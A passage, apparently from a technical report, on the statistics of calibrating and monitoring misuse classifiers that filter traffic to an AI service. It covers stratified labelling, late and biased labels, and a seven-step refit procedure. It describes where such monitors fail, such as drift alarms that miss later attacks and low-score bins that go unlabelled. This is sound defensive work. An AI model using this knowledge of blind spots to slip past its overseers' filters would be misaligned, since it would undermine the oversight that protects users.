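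Sampling traffic at random would take about 140,000 labels, because only one request in a thousand lands in the top bin. Scoring those requests first and labelling only a random sample from each bin, as suggested earlier, cuts this to about 11,500.

The three middle bins account for four fifths of those labels. In the earlier example with human review, the filter sent every item with a probability between 0.01 and 0.8 to a reviewer, so items go to review whether their bin's rate is 0.025 or 0.035. If a bin's true rate is 0.03, a sample of about 300 labels would show that the rate is above 0.01 roughly four times out of five. Using 300 labels for each middle bin reduces the total to about 3,100.

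The number of labels needed to certify an error rate depends far more on how close the rate is to the threshold than on the number of bins. Priye and colleagues calculate how many labels give an 80% chance of certifying that an error rate is below 10%. If the true rate is 5%, a single group needs 179 labels, and fifty groups certified together need 450 each. If the true rate is 9%, each of the fifty needs 13,407. An operator may therefore find it less work to send a bin near the threshold to reviewers than to determine which side the bin is on.

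Sampling by bin also reduces the labelling needed to estimate the base rate. The operator multiplies each bin's misuse rate by its share of traffic and adds up the results. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) recommends this method for reporting how much violating content a platform misses. A poor classifier makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it, because people assign the labels.

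To get the most precise total from a fixed number of labels, the operator should give each bin a number proportional to

W × √(r(1 − r)),

where W is the bin's share of traffic and r its misuse rate. This rule is called Neyman allocation, and *Political Discussion is Abundant in Non-political Subreddits (and Less Toxic)* (2021) uses it to estimate how many Reddit comments are political. With the bins in the table, it takes about 4,000 labels to estimate the base rate with a standard error of 0.05 percentage points, compared with 20,000 random labels. The low bins still receive 40% of the labels because they hold 90% of the traffic.

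The rule depends on the rates that the operator is trying to estimate. *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources* (2016) proposes two practical solutions to this problem. The deployed map's old bin values can serve as a first guess, but a bin with an old value of zero would then get no labels, and a new attack there would go unnoticed. Every bin therefore needs a minimum number of labels.

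The Reddit study took separate samples for political and non-political communities, because its classifier might make more mistakes in one than in the other. A misuse classifier may likewise need separate samples for different languages or products, which multiplies the labelling cost. When some score ranges have few labels, the operator can be more cautious in those ranges alone. Kim, Catheland and Ailamaki (2026), in *Fast LLM-Based Semantic Filtering*, do this for a cheap model that passes doubtful documents to a more expensive one. They add a safety margin only where labels are scarce, so fewer documents go to the expensive model.

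An operator can make an item's chance of selection for review rise smoothly with its score instead of using bins. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) does this and weights each labelled item by 1/p, where p is its chance of selection. An item with a 1% chance of selection counts as 100 items. The operator must record p when drawing the sample, because p is hard to reconstruct later.

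### Late and missing labels

Labels that arrive late can make recent traffic look safer than it is. Suppose a bin has a true misuse rate of 0.08, but investigators confirm only half of the misuse within a week. If the operator counts everything else as benign, last week's rate appears to be 0.04. With a blocking threshold of 0.048, the filter would stop blocking items in that bin. The operator can avoid this by fitting the map only on items old enough for nearly all their labels to have arrived, though the map then describes older traffic.

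The filter's decisions also affect which items get labelled. Suppose it blocks 1,000 requests, of which 900 are misuse. Forty of the 100 benign users appeal, but only ten of the attackers do. The misuse rate among appeals is then 20%, while the true rate among blocked requests is 90%. For passed items, user reports overstate the misuse rate, because people mostly report the harmful ones. If all labels come from reviewers who see only items with middling scores, the lowest and highest bins have no labels.

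A random sample of both blocked and passed items solves this. A reviewer can judge a blocked request from its text. But if the classifier scores answers, a request blocked before an answer was generated leaves nothing to judge, so the operator would have to generate an answer without sending it to the user. Where privacy rules forbid reading the traffic, as in the services Faulkner and colleagues describe, such sampling is impossible.

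Labels collected for retraining are also unsuitable for fitting a calibration map. Xin and colleagues retrained their toxicity classifier on a set of difficult examples, 35% of which was reserved for toxic comments with low scores. A map fitted to those examples would assign far too high a probability of misuse to low scores, because the selection depended on the labels. Retraining raised the share of toxic comments the classifier detected from 84.5% to 87.8% on later comments from one site, and from 71.1% to 85.2% on a different dataset. But retraining also changes the scores, so the new classifier needs a new map fitted on a separate sample.

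### An operating procedure

The evidence supports the following procedure for an operator who can label some traffic.

1. **Fit the map for probabilities and keep the raw score for ranking.** Store the logit difference and use it to set the blocking threshold. Choose the bin edges from recent unlabelled traffic, with narrow bins at the top, and merge neighbouring bins whose rates are in the wrong order. With only a few dozen labels, fit Platt scaling to the logit instead.
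2. **Hold out labels that no fit uses.** Keep all versions of the same attack together, either in the fitting data or in the test data. Compare the new map with the old one and with the raw scores, especially near the thresholds. The test set needs enough misuse to be informative. If the detection rate is about 80%, it takes 400 misuse items to measure it with a standard error of two points.
3. **Log what a later refit will need.** For each item, record the logit difference, the versions of the classifier and map, the time, the product and language, and what the filter did. For each labelled item, add its chance of selection, who labelled it and when the label arrived.
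4. **Label a random sample from every bin on a schedule.** A conditional shift may never set off an alarm on the scores. If the rate in a low bin rises from 0.0002 to 0.02, a sample of 300 will contain about six misuse items, where before it would usually have contained none.
5. **Set alarms on real, mixed traffic, and keep the original reference.** Sandoval and Topcu added each attack they had dealt with to the reference traffic. In two of five sequences of attacks, a later attack then failed to set off the alarm. Comparing new traffic with the original reference as well may show a gradual build-up.
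6. **After an alarm, label a sample before changing the map.** If the odds of misuse have changed by about the same factor in every bin, correcting for the new base rate may be enough. If only some bins have changed, refit those bins. If misuse and benign items now fall in the same bins, the classifier needs retraining or the filter needs another source of information.
7. **Refit when the meaning of a score changes.** A new classifier version, prompt template or misuse policy calls for new labels even if no alarm has gone off. Otherwise, refit when scheduled labels show that a bin's rate has crossed a decision threshold, and use the new map only if it does better on the held-out labels.
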